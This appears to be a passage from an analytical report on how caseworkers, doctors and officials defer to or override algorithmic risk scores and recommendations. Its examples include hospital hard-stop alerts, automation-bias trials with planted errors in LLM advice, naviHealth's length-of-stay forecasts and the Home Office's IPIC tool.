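Some campaigners want to abolish the low level, because a man may become most dangerous when his partner reports him. In 2021 that would have raised the number of cases entitled to at least medium-level protection from about 9,000 to 69,000. Unless police numbers rose too, the women already at medium risk would probably have received less protection. The judge Victoria Rosell has proposed a narrower change, in which the level would rise automatically, without an officer having to override it, when a man under a restraining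 order has agreed visits with the children (El Periódico de Ceuta, *Repunte de crímenes machistas en 2026*, 2026).

A second officer could also review a random sample of low ratings, and the reports they were based on, without knowing what happened afterwards. The 2025 protocol already requires a specialist police unit to add a full report to VioGén after every killing or attempted killing. Those reports can show which warning signs the police missed in the worst cases, but only a sample of ordinary cases would show how often officers see the same signs and leave the level at low.

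## Hospitals: warnings that block an order, and doctors who follow wrong advice

Medical researchers can test whether doctors follow wrong advice by putting it into invented patient cases where the researchers already know the right answer. Researchers can't test Spanish police this directly, because they would have to give officers a false risk level for a real woman to see whether the officers raise it. Medical researchers have also randomised how hard it is to override a warning about a real prescription.

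### A drug order that needed a phone call

Doctors in American hospitals order drugs through software that checks each order for dangers such as allergies, wrong doses and interactions with other drugs. A passive alert appears on the screen and needs no response. A soft stop usually requires the doctor only to acknowledge the warning before proceeding, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents the action or allows it only if a third party overrides the block. The second kind is medicine's version of a rule that only a supervisor can override.

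*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of such a block, which the two and their colleagues had published the year before. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (TMP/sulfa), an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some went ahead anyway.

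From August 2006 the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals, nearly all of them resident doctors, either to keep getting those phone calls or to get a near-hard stop. Clinicians in the second group saw an on-screen warning that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could drop one of the drugs or phone the pharmacy to get the order through. They could order both drugs without phoning only by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular type of pneumonia, which they did for just seven alerts.

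Clinicians in both groups could therefore learn of the same danger and discuss it with a pharmacist. In the control group a prescription stood unless the clinician changed it after the call, while in the other group it was blocked until the clinician made the call. This is close to the comparison missing in child protection, between a warning that only advises and the same warning with a consequence attached.

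| | Near-hard stop | Phone call from a pharmacist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians who triggered an alert, or would have | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts, or orders that would have caused one | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |

Clinicians who got the hard stop reordered the drug after 43% of alerts, about half the control group's rate of 87%. Strom and Schinnar write that these clinicians were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed when the trial ended.

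The researchers called it the "desired response" if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, so a doctor who gave up on an urgently needed antibiotic would also have counted as a success. The researchers looked for such cases every month and found four. One patient got TMP/sulfa three days late, a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment, and two got warfarin one day and three days late. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm. The university's ethics board still stopped the trial after about six months of a planned seven. The board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether having a control group was ethical.

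It is hard to say whether the board was right, because the researchers did not count the bleeds that the alert prevented. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefit outweighed the harm. If all four patients were among the 52 whose orders triggered the alert, about one in 13 of them went without a drug they needed. Clinicians backed down after 111 of the 194 alerts, compared with about 26 if they had done so at the control group's rate. But the roughly 85 extra reversals involved at most 52 patients, and presumably only a few of those patients would have bled.

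### When a senior doctor has to approve the exception

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea in hospital patients. Some people carry it without being ill, so a doctor who tests a patient whose diarrhoea comes from laxatives may get a positive result and prescribe unnecessary antibiotics. Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing*, report how UNC Medical Center in North Carolina tried to discourage such tests. An alert it introduced in 2020 did not improve testing. In May 2022 it began blocking test orders that broke the guidelines unless a senior doctor from its antibiotic team approved an exception.

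The hospital recorded the outcomes of doctors' requests, but the American federal courts have not published the outcomes of their probation officers' requests. Over about six months, doctors placed 85 orders that broke the guidelines. For 32 of these, they had approval from someone other than the antibiotic team or no approval. The team reviewed the other 53, approving 33 and refusing 20.

The refusals look sound, since none of the 20 patients later received antibiotics for the infection, and the one who later needed a test during the same stay tested negative. But with so few patients, the true rate of harmful refusals could be as high as about 14%.

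The number of tests fell by far more than the refusals can explain. Doctors ordered 954 tests in the study period, 175 fewer than in the same period a year earlier, when they ordered 1,129. Most of the drop must have come from orders that doctors never placed, because they had learned the guideline, didn't want to ask, or had fewer patients who needed testing. Doughman and colleagues followed up the patients whose tests the team refused, but that can't show whether a doctor who never asked had a good reason to test. The same problem arises at a hotline when a screener doesn't voice her disagreement.

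Doctors bypassed the approval step in 53% of the orders that broke the guidelines in the first month and 33% in the sixth. An associate chief medical officer emailed some of them to ask why. Three of the 18 hadn't known about the rule, and two said the patient had refused laxatives, although the chart didn't show it. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, recommends involving doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops, to make workarounds less likely (ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds in the acute* (2023)).

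*Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a soft stop against testing patients on laxatives didn't change a New York hospital's infection rate, even though a doctor spent six months contacting everyone who ignored it. A hard stop with no exceptions then brought the rate down. But hospitals report this rate from positive tests and can face financial penalties if it is high, and an infected patient who isn't tested doesn't raise it. The hard stop may have lowered the rate by removing false positives, which would be reassuring. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections*, a study of another hard stop, gives this explanation some support because it found no reported harm from delayed testing.

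Evidence on prescribing alerts in general is favourable but weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found better prescribing. Prescribing improved in 62% of the randomised trials and 89% of the other studies, so some of the apparent benefit may come from looser study designs. Eleven studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. In a Greek study, infections after surgery rose, though the researchers considered the level acceptable. All four studies that used only passive alerts found better prescribing, which suggests that a warning can be useful without stopping the prescriber, but none of the four was a randomised trial.

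### How many dismissals are right?

Doctors override most of the warnings they are free to override. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found average override rates of 46% to 96% in 23 studies. Federal probation officers overrode only about one assessment in ten, and their overrides made the predictions less accurate. Doctors' overrides are much easier to defend, since reviewers of the patients' records judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study.

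How often reviewers approved of doctors dismissing an alert depended heavily on the type of alert. In every study that judged dismissals of allergy warnings, reviewers approved at least 63% of them, but for warnings about interactions between drugs the figure ranged from 0% to 95%. Careless reviewing probably doesn't explain this range, because reviewers within the same study mostly agreed with each other. Differences in criteria may explain it, since each study drew up its own. For example, one of the most common reasons for dismissing an alert was that the doctor "will monitor" the patient, and a reviewer who accepts that reason without checking whether anybody did may approve many more dismissals than one who checks.

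*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at the doctors and other prescribers who overrode drug interaction alerts most often. Prescribers at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals received 24,849 of these alerts in three years and accepted 40% of them. The researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 158 overrides put patients at greater risk of problems such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

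Doctors are often right to dismiss alerts because many are irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts about 20 drugs and found that only 28, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher among all alerts. Doctors did not override 182 of the 382 alerts, and at least 154 of those must have been irrelevant.

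A doctor who dismissed all 382 alerts without reading them would have been right 93% of the time but missed all 28 alerts that mattered. The share of appropriate overrides is therefore as ambiguous as the override rate. It can be high because doctors judge each alert well, or because nearly all the alerts are wrong and doctors have stopped reading them.

The second possibility is alert fatigue, which Ray and Wilson (2026) define as dismissing alerts because there are too many or they are irrelevant. They add that the criteria for identifying it are poorly defined. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can turn overriding into a habit, so that doctors overlook true alarms as well. To tell alert fatigue apart from good judgement, a hospital has to count how many relevant alerts its doctors dismissed.

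Turning every alert into a hard stop would keep doctors from dismissing alerts by reflex, but hospitals would not have enough staff to handle the calls. The hospital software in the study of 382 alerts produced 39,286 alerts in about 11 months, or roughly 117 a day. If each one required a five-minute call to a pharmacist, the calls would take nearly ten hours a day, and most would be unnecessary. Hard stops are practical only for a few dangers that the software identifies reliably. A mandatory threshold that covers a quarter of all reports has the same problem, since a supervisor who spends the day lifting unnecessary flags may also start lifting them by habit.

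### Doctors who follow planted errors

Doctors who dismiss nine alerts in ten can still trust software too much, because both habits can save a busy doctor effort. An alert interrupts an order that the doctor thought was finished, and dismissing it avoids going back over the order. Accepting a suggested diagnosis also saves work, because the doctor doesn't have to reach one alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but no such product existed. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

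| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were about equally accurate when the suggestions were right. Experience helped only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm, because it also includes any help that the right suggestions gave. The test was also severe, because the suggestions were all correct at first and then wrong in 30% of cases.

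In the mid-Atlantic city, the bail judges who beat the algorithm didn't differ in experience from the others. One possible reason is that judges never learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released, whereas a radiologist can find out what a biopsy showed.

Language models may make the problem worse, because they can put a wrong answer in fluent and confident prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

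Doctors who received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations had no errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7) averaged over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases.

All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The training didn't protect them from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of wrong advice.

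Warnings about particular cases did help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

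That is about half the loss in the 2025 trial, though with a different model and a wide margin of error. The method may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones, because three other models will often detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted but could miss one that language models tend to share.

### Reasons can make wrong advice more convincing

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether a list of reasons beside Allegheny's score would have exposed its missing records or persuaded staff not to look. Both effects seem to have occurred in a study of doctors, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), which tested an assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether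 its sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged the sources, so some may have found a source convincing because they were already inclined to accept the assistant's answer. But when the assistant was right and the doctor wrong, doctors accepted its answer 77% of the time if a source seemed to support it and 34% if none did. An agency that removed the reasons to keep staff from being persuaded by wrong advice would also make them less likely to accept correct advice.

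The form of an explanation may matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors, but their figures for wrong advice give this little support. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning and 30.6% with the model's standard, largely unexplained answer. Those shown a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the wrong diagnosis at the top of the list 80% of the time. The step-by-step version was also right more often than the other two, so some of its advantage may have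 come from better advice.

### Counting the errors that advice causes

Published rates of automation bias range from a few per cent to a half, partly because researchers use different denominators. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. They gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where this mistake was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among the rest must be higher. Time pressure did not make the mistake more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

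In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected or did not respond to 16% of the correct ones. A group can therefore trust a tool too much in some cases and too little in others, and a general instruction to trust it less would reduce acceptance of incorrect recommendations but increase rejection of correct ones.

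Some people who accept a wrong recommendation would have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and an AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% of the time if they couldn't. The advice therefore accounts for at most 17 of the 56 percentage points, and even that difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Overall, the assistant helped, raising the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one from 62% to 75%. The paper's listed affiliations include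 the company that makes the assistant.

Figures from workplaces, such as the 95% agreement rate for VioGén, usually lack this comparison.

### What a child abuse hotline can borrow

Medicine can produce this evidence because it can often check an answer quickly. A blood test shows within days whether a patient's warfarin has become dangerous, and the Philadelphia trial was still running when researchers found the four patients who had missed treatment. A county that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years has to wait two years to check the prediction, and its own decision may change the outcome in the meantime.

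The percentages from the planted-error experiments don't apply to a hotline. An invented patient has a correct diagnosis, but a score of 19 is only a probability, so it isn't wrong merely because the child never enters foster care. The effect may still be in the same direction. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This would make a two-year forecast more dangerous than a mammogram category. However, Allegheny's staff could check the records behind the forecast, and they coped well with scores that were too low.

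The traffic light that helped doctors would be hard to copy. A second model trained on the same county's records would have the same gaps as the first, so the light could be green when both were wrong.

A block also has different consequences in the two settings. A hospital's hard stop blocks an order, so the patient goes without whatever was ordered while the doctor seeks permission. Allegheny's high-risk default sends an investigator, so a child in danger loses little if a supervisor is slow to decide on an override request. The Philadelphia delays are more relevant to the county's low-risk protocol, under which a child gets no visit until a supervisor acts.

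Hospitals and hotlines also differ in who gives permission. A pharmacist usually knows more about drug interactions than a resident doctor, and a specialist in antibiotics knows more about when to test for *C. difficile*. A hotline supervisor has authority and often experience, but reads the same file as the screener and usually hasn't spoken to the caller. The hospital results may therefore overstate how useful a supervisor's approval is.

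A hotline could easily record requests, refusals and workarounds, as the North Carolina hospital did. It could also check whether the refusals were right, because when an Allegheny supervisor refuses to close a flagged report, an investigator visits the family without knowing the score. If those visits lead to services much less often than visits to other flagged families, supervisors are probably refusing too many good requests. The county could find this out within months.

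## Freedom to disagree on paper: an insurer's forecasts and an immigration case tool

When a hospital blocks a prescription until a pharmacist agrees, the prescriber plainly needs permission to disagree. Two other organisations deny that their software binds anyone. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, called its forecasts of patients' recovery a guide, but employees described a performance target that made it risky to depart from them. The UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system, says its officials are free to reject its case-sorting software's recommendations, but it designed the software to ask for a written explanation only from officials who did not accept one.

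### A forecast of when a patient can go home

Many older Americans have Medicare Advantage, public health insurance that the government pays private companies to run. After a hospital stay, some need rehabilitation in a nursing home, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it. NaviHealth managed this care for UnitedHealth, which bought it in 2020, and for other insurers.

NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, assesses a patient's mobility and cognitive capacity and predicts their medical needs, length of stay and discharge date, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, summarised in The Hospitalist, describes the software as comparing the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of 6 million patients. A forecast made this way can be right on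 average but badly wrong for a patient who catches an infection in the second week.

Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, followed the case of a patient called Walter. The software had forecast that she would stay 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria. Two days later, her insurer, Security Health Plan (a naviHealth client, not UnitedHealth), refused further payment. On paper, a doctor had assessed her, but we can't tell from that whether the doctor would have reached the same view without the forecast.

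### A target of a few hours

In 2021, naviHealth employees complained internally that senior staff were blocking their efforts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Some of the patients still needed daily infusions for infections, according to internal communications reported by STAT (2023).

The company then set a target for case managers, the employees who follow each patient's stay, according to documents that STAT obtained. In 2022 it told them to keep stays within 3% of the forecast number of days, and in 2023 it narrowed the margin to 1%. An article archived by the AI Incident Database reports that case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One of them, Lynch, told STAT that she lost her job both for missing the target and for falling behind on her paperwork.

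One per cent of 16.6 days is four hours. Nobody can manage a single patient's recovery that closely, so the target makes more sense as an average over many patients, and STAT's summary of its *Denied by AI* series for the Online Journalism Awards calls it an "overall target". But under an average, extra days for one patient can mean fewer for another. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients with forecasts like Walter's, or 332 days in all. A 3% margin allows about ten extra days between them, while a 1% margin allows about three. If one patient with an infection needs four more days, the manager misses the 1% target unless another patient goes home early.

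The target also makes the forecast look more accurate in the company's data than it is, because most patients will leave around the forecast day if payment stops then. Allegheny's removal score has a similar weakness.

Doctors employed by naviHealth reviewed disputed cases, so case managers did not make the final decision. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that these doctors deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued that a patient needed more time. If they usually did so, they were something like supervisors who could override the algorithm but seldom did.

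UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage, and told Healthcare Dive that it bases these decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Both this and the employees' account could be true. A case manager under pressure might send a patient's file for review on the forecast day instead of a week later, and a doctor would then apply Medicare's criteria and sign the decision. The forecast would still have determined which patients had to justify staying in the nursing home, and when.

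### What investigators and the court have established

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Using company records, they found that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 22.7% of requests for post-hospital care in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. The rise is a good reason to look harder at the company, but it doesn't measure the effect of the reported target, because the requests were for approval in advance and the target concerned how long patients stayed after admission.

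The lawsuit, brought in November 2023 by the estate of Gene Lokken and other patients or their representatives, challenges the forecasts directly. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement, and that more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal are reversed. They also say that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, of 10,000 patients refused payment, about 20 would appeal and at least 18 would win. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so the 90% can't be used as an error rate for the other 9,980, but the fact that those patients didn't appeal doesn't show that the company was right to refuse them either.

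In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let only the contract claims in the case go ahead, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say that software made them. The court may therefore have to decide whether a doctor who signs what the forecast implies has made a coverage decision as the contract promised.

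Law360 reports that in March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs internal records, including any that show whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose expert evidence supporting a class action, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients too.

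UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies all liability. The company admits that Lokken's medical records show a fractured leg and ankle, that he was having physical therapy in July 2022, and that his plan did not cover the services he received after it refused payment. It disputes the plaintiffs' account of how it decided to refuse. By then the court had dismissed most of the original claims and had not certified a class. The evidence for the 1% target therefore still comes from documents and employees' accounts that journalists have published, and no court has ruled on whether the target changed anyone's care.

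### Rules that require somebody to decide

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including the medical history and the treating doctor's recommendations. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, explained that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but can't end a patient's care on the prediction alone and must reassess the patient's condition first. A physician or another suitably qualified professional must review a refusal on medical grounds.

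Several states have passed similar laws. California's, in force since January 2025, reserves decisions about medical necessity for licensed clinicians and forbids insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Texas bars the firms that review claims from using an automated system to make all or part of the decision to refuse. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, exercise independent judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. These laws do little to help patients like Lokken, because federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

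The federal rule would have required naviHealth to reassess Walter before stopping payment. That would protect him if the reviewer had the time and independence to disagree with the forecast, but the protection would be weak if the company also judged its staff by how closely stays matched the forecast. An insurer can comply with a rule about who decides and still use a target to influence the decision, and the clinician's signature in the file won't show whether it did.

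### One click to agree, a written reason to refuse

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool searches immigration records for people officials might take action on next. Staff write rules that include or exclude people who meet set conditions, and the software returns the matches in order of priority. It does not use a risk score like Allegheny's. Managers can narrow the list, for instance by age or nationality, and pass it to groups of caseworkers.

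The campaign group Privacy International spent a year getting documents about the tool. One of them, the Home Office's *Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023), sets out what officials must do when preparing people's removal from the country.

| Decision | Steps in IPIC |
| --- | --- |
| Accept | Click "Accept", then "Submit" to confirm that the main case records are up to date |
| Reject | Click "Reject", tick at least one reason, write an explanation, confirm |
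| Put on hold | Click "Place on hold", select a reason, write an explanation, confirm |

An unsure official therefore has to write something too, so agreeing with the recommendation is the only choice that requires no writing. The manual also warns against using the hold routinely. After rejecting a recommendation, the official should also correct the other case records where necessary, or the software may recommend the same person again.

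Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* argues that officials with heavy caseloads and targets will approve recommendations because that is less work than scrutinising and rejecting one. The group also objects that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Under the manual, rejected cases stay on their list for 20 days and accepted ones for five.

The written reason is the better of these two arguments. The difference in time limits may have an innocent cause, since an accepted case has moved on to the next stage and a late change of mind in IPIC might not stop it. Even the written reason may matter less than it seems, because after accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter the action in the main casework system. If the same official has to do that work, rejecting the recommendation with two sentences of explanation could be the quicker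 way to clear a case. Which option is easier depends on how each office divides its work, which the manual doesn't specify.

The Home Office sensibly asked for explanations to find faults in its rules and data. Allegheny's designers wanted override reasons for the same purpose. But asking only about rejections reveals only the faults that officials noticed. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which immigration records showed the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. The manual requires officials to check the main records before deciding, which won't help if the mistake is in those records.

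The one-sided requirement probably still holds at the end of 2026, though this is uncertain. The manual dates from January 2023. In October 2024 the Home Office was still citing its user guides as evidence of how staff use the tool, and Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed in August 2025, objects to "design nudges" towards acceptance. The Home Office hasn't announced removing the requirement. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists the tool among the systems that the immigration service is trying out or using.

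### The department's reply

The Home Office's fullest defence appears in *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator. The department says IPIC only makes recommendations. It also says that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and has "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". The statement about targets directly addresses one worry and distinguishes IPIC from what naviHealth's staff described. It does not rule out targets for the number of cases an official completes, which would also favour whichever answer is faster.

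However, managers and caseworkers can download a report from the software that lists each decision, its date and the official who made it. There is no study of whether the report puts pressure on officials, as Allegheny's monthly count of overrides did on its staff.

The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International says training materials mention recommendations about deportations, immigration bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets European citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit stay. The Home Office replies that IPIC never recommends whether to grant or refuse an application or bail, and only suggests which case an official should take up next. If so, carelessly accepting a recommendation may only lead an official to take up the wrong case, and a later decision can still correct the mistake. But being picked could matter a great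 deal to a person whom officials then take steps to remove from the UK.

The regulator accepted the department's description and let it keep the remaining details secret. But the ruling was about disclosure, and nobody had asked the regulator to test how carefully officials review recommendations. That question is part of the 2025 complaint, which could lead to a ban on unlawful use of the tool, according to Computer Weekly. Privacy International's page on the complaint lists no decision.

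### How these pressures differ from an approval rule

A supervisor-only rule, a performance target and a one-sided form all discourage disagreement, but having a good reason to disagree helps more under some of them than others.

| | Supervisor's approval | NaviHealth's reported target | IPIC's written reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to the worker | Persuading someone who may refuse | Less room for later exceptions, and perhaps the job | A few minutes' writing |
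| Does a stronger case make it cheaper? | Yes, if the supervisor listens | No | Slightly, because it is easier to explain |
| Trace of a disagreement the worker dropped | None | None | None |
| Trace of a disagreement the worker pursued | A request and an answer, if the agency logs both | A longer stay, and perhaps an internal argument | A rejection with reasons |

An approval rule can filter out mistaken requests if the supervisor can tell them from sound ones. Under a target, nobody makes that distinction. A case manager with unusually sick patients will miss the target more often than a careless colleague with healthy ones, so the careless colleague will look better. The text box doesn't separate good objections from bad either, except that an official may not bother to write up a vague doubt.

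The target may be much harsher than the form. A few minutes' writing might deter an official who is tired or only half convinced, but it is unlikely to stop one who is sure that the software has picked the wrong person. The threat of dismissal can stop even that official. A target's effect also builds up over the month. Staff may face no consequences for the first exception but serious ones by the fifth, so two identical patients could be treated differently because of when they arrived.

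Both can be harder to challenge than an approval rule. Anyone who reads Allegheny's procedures can see that a screener can't close a flagged report alone. A naviHealth file shows only a clinician's assessment, and an IPIC record shows only that an official chose to accept the recommendation. Those records would look the same if every clinician and official had actually agreed with the software.

### Data that would show whether staff deferred

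For naviHealth, the most useful data would be each patient's forecast and actual length of stay from 2021 to 2023. Patients recover at different rates, so their stays should vary around the forecast. If stays clustered on the forecast day, and did so more tightly when the margin fell from 3% to 1%, the target is the likely cause, because recovery did not become more predictable that year. Running the same model on similar patients whose insurers set no such target would show how much variation to expect.

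A sharper test would compare patients with the same condition and the same forecast, some whose case managers have already used up the margin on their average and others whose managers have days to spare. If the first group regularly gets fewer days, the reason can't be medical. Hospital readmissions and deaths in the following weeks would help show whether the lost days mattered. UnitedHealth presumably holds most of these records, and the March 2026 order may bring some of them into the lawsuit, though the public may never see them.

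The Home Office could find out more easily. Its software gives caseworkers the next recommendation in the queue, so officials in the same group should see broadly similar cases over time. If one official rejects 2% of recommendations and another rejects 20%, at least one is probably deciding badly, though the rates alone can't show which. A senior official could then judge a random sample of cases where the recommendation was accepted, using the underlying files and without knowing what the software had recommended. The department already checks random samples every year, but it describes these as checks of its data and rules and doesn't mention officials' decisions.

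The department could also test the form itself by dropping the compulsory explanation for half its work groups, chosen at random, for a few months. If those groups rejected 14% of recommendations and the others 10%, the requirement had been preventing about four rejections in every hundred cases, and the senior reviewer could say how many of the four were right. A useful second trial would be to require a reason for one in twenty acceptances, chosen at random. This would take little time and give the department its first written evidence of why officials agree with recommendations.

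## Who answers for the decision: law and the human in the middle

Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have intellectual disabilities, took their seven-month-old daughter to a Pittsburgh hospital in October 2021 because she kept refusing her bottle. Less than four weeks later, Allegheny County placed her in foster care. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, says in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that their caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk," when they asked how to get their daughter back.

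The Allegheny County Department of Human Services states that neither the investigator nor any other caseworker ever sees the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) score. The Hackneys can't check this, because the county won't tell them whether their daughter had a score or what it was.

### The family's account and the county's

Ward (2024), in *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*, gives the Hackneys' account from their lawsuit. On 10 November 2021 the state's child abuse hotline passed the county a report that both parents and an aunt had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often the baby needed to eat. A caseworker began investigating five days later and noted that the baby was fed two to three times a day. The Hackneys say their daughter ate six to nine times a day, because several relatives took turns feeding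 her, and that the caseworker misunderstood. On 17 November a supervisor applied for emergency custody, and the county took the girl the next day.

The remark about the machine is second-hand, since Frank was repeating what the parents said the caseworker had told them. *News and commentary round-up, week ending April 7, 2026* (2026), published by NCCPR, a group that campaigns against needless removals, presents the remark as the caseworker's reason for taking the child. In Frank's account, however, the caseworker made it later, when the parents wanted the child back.

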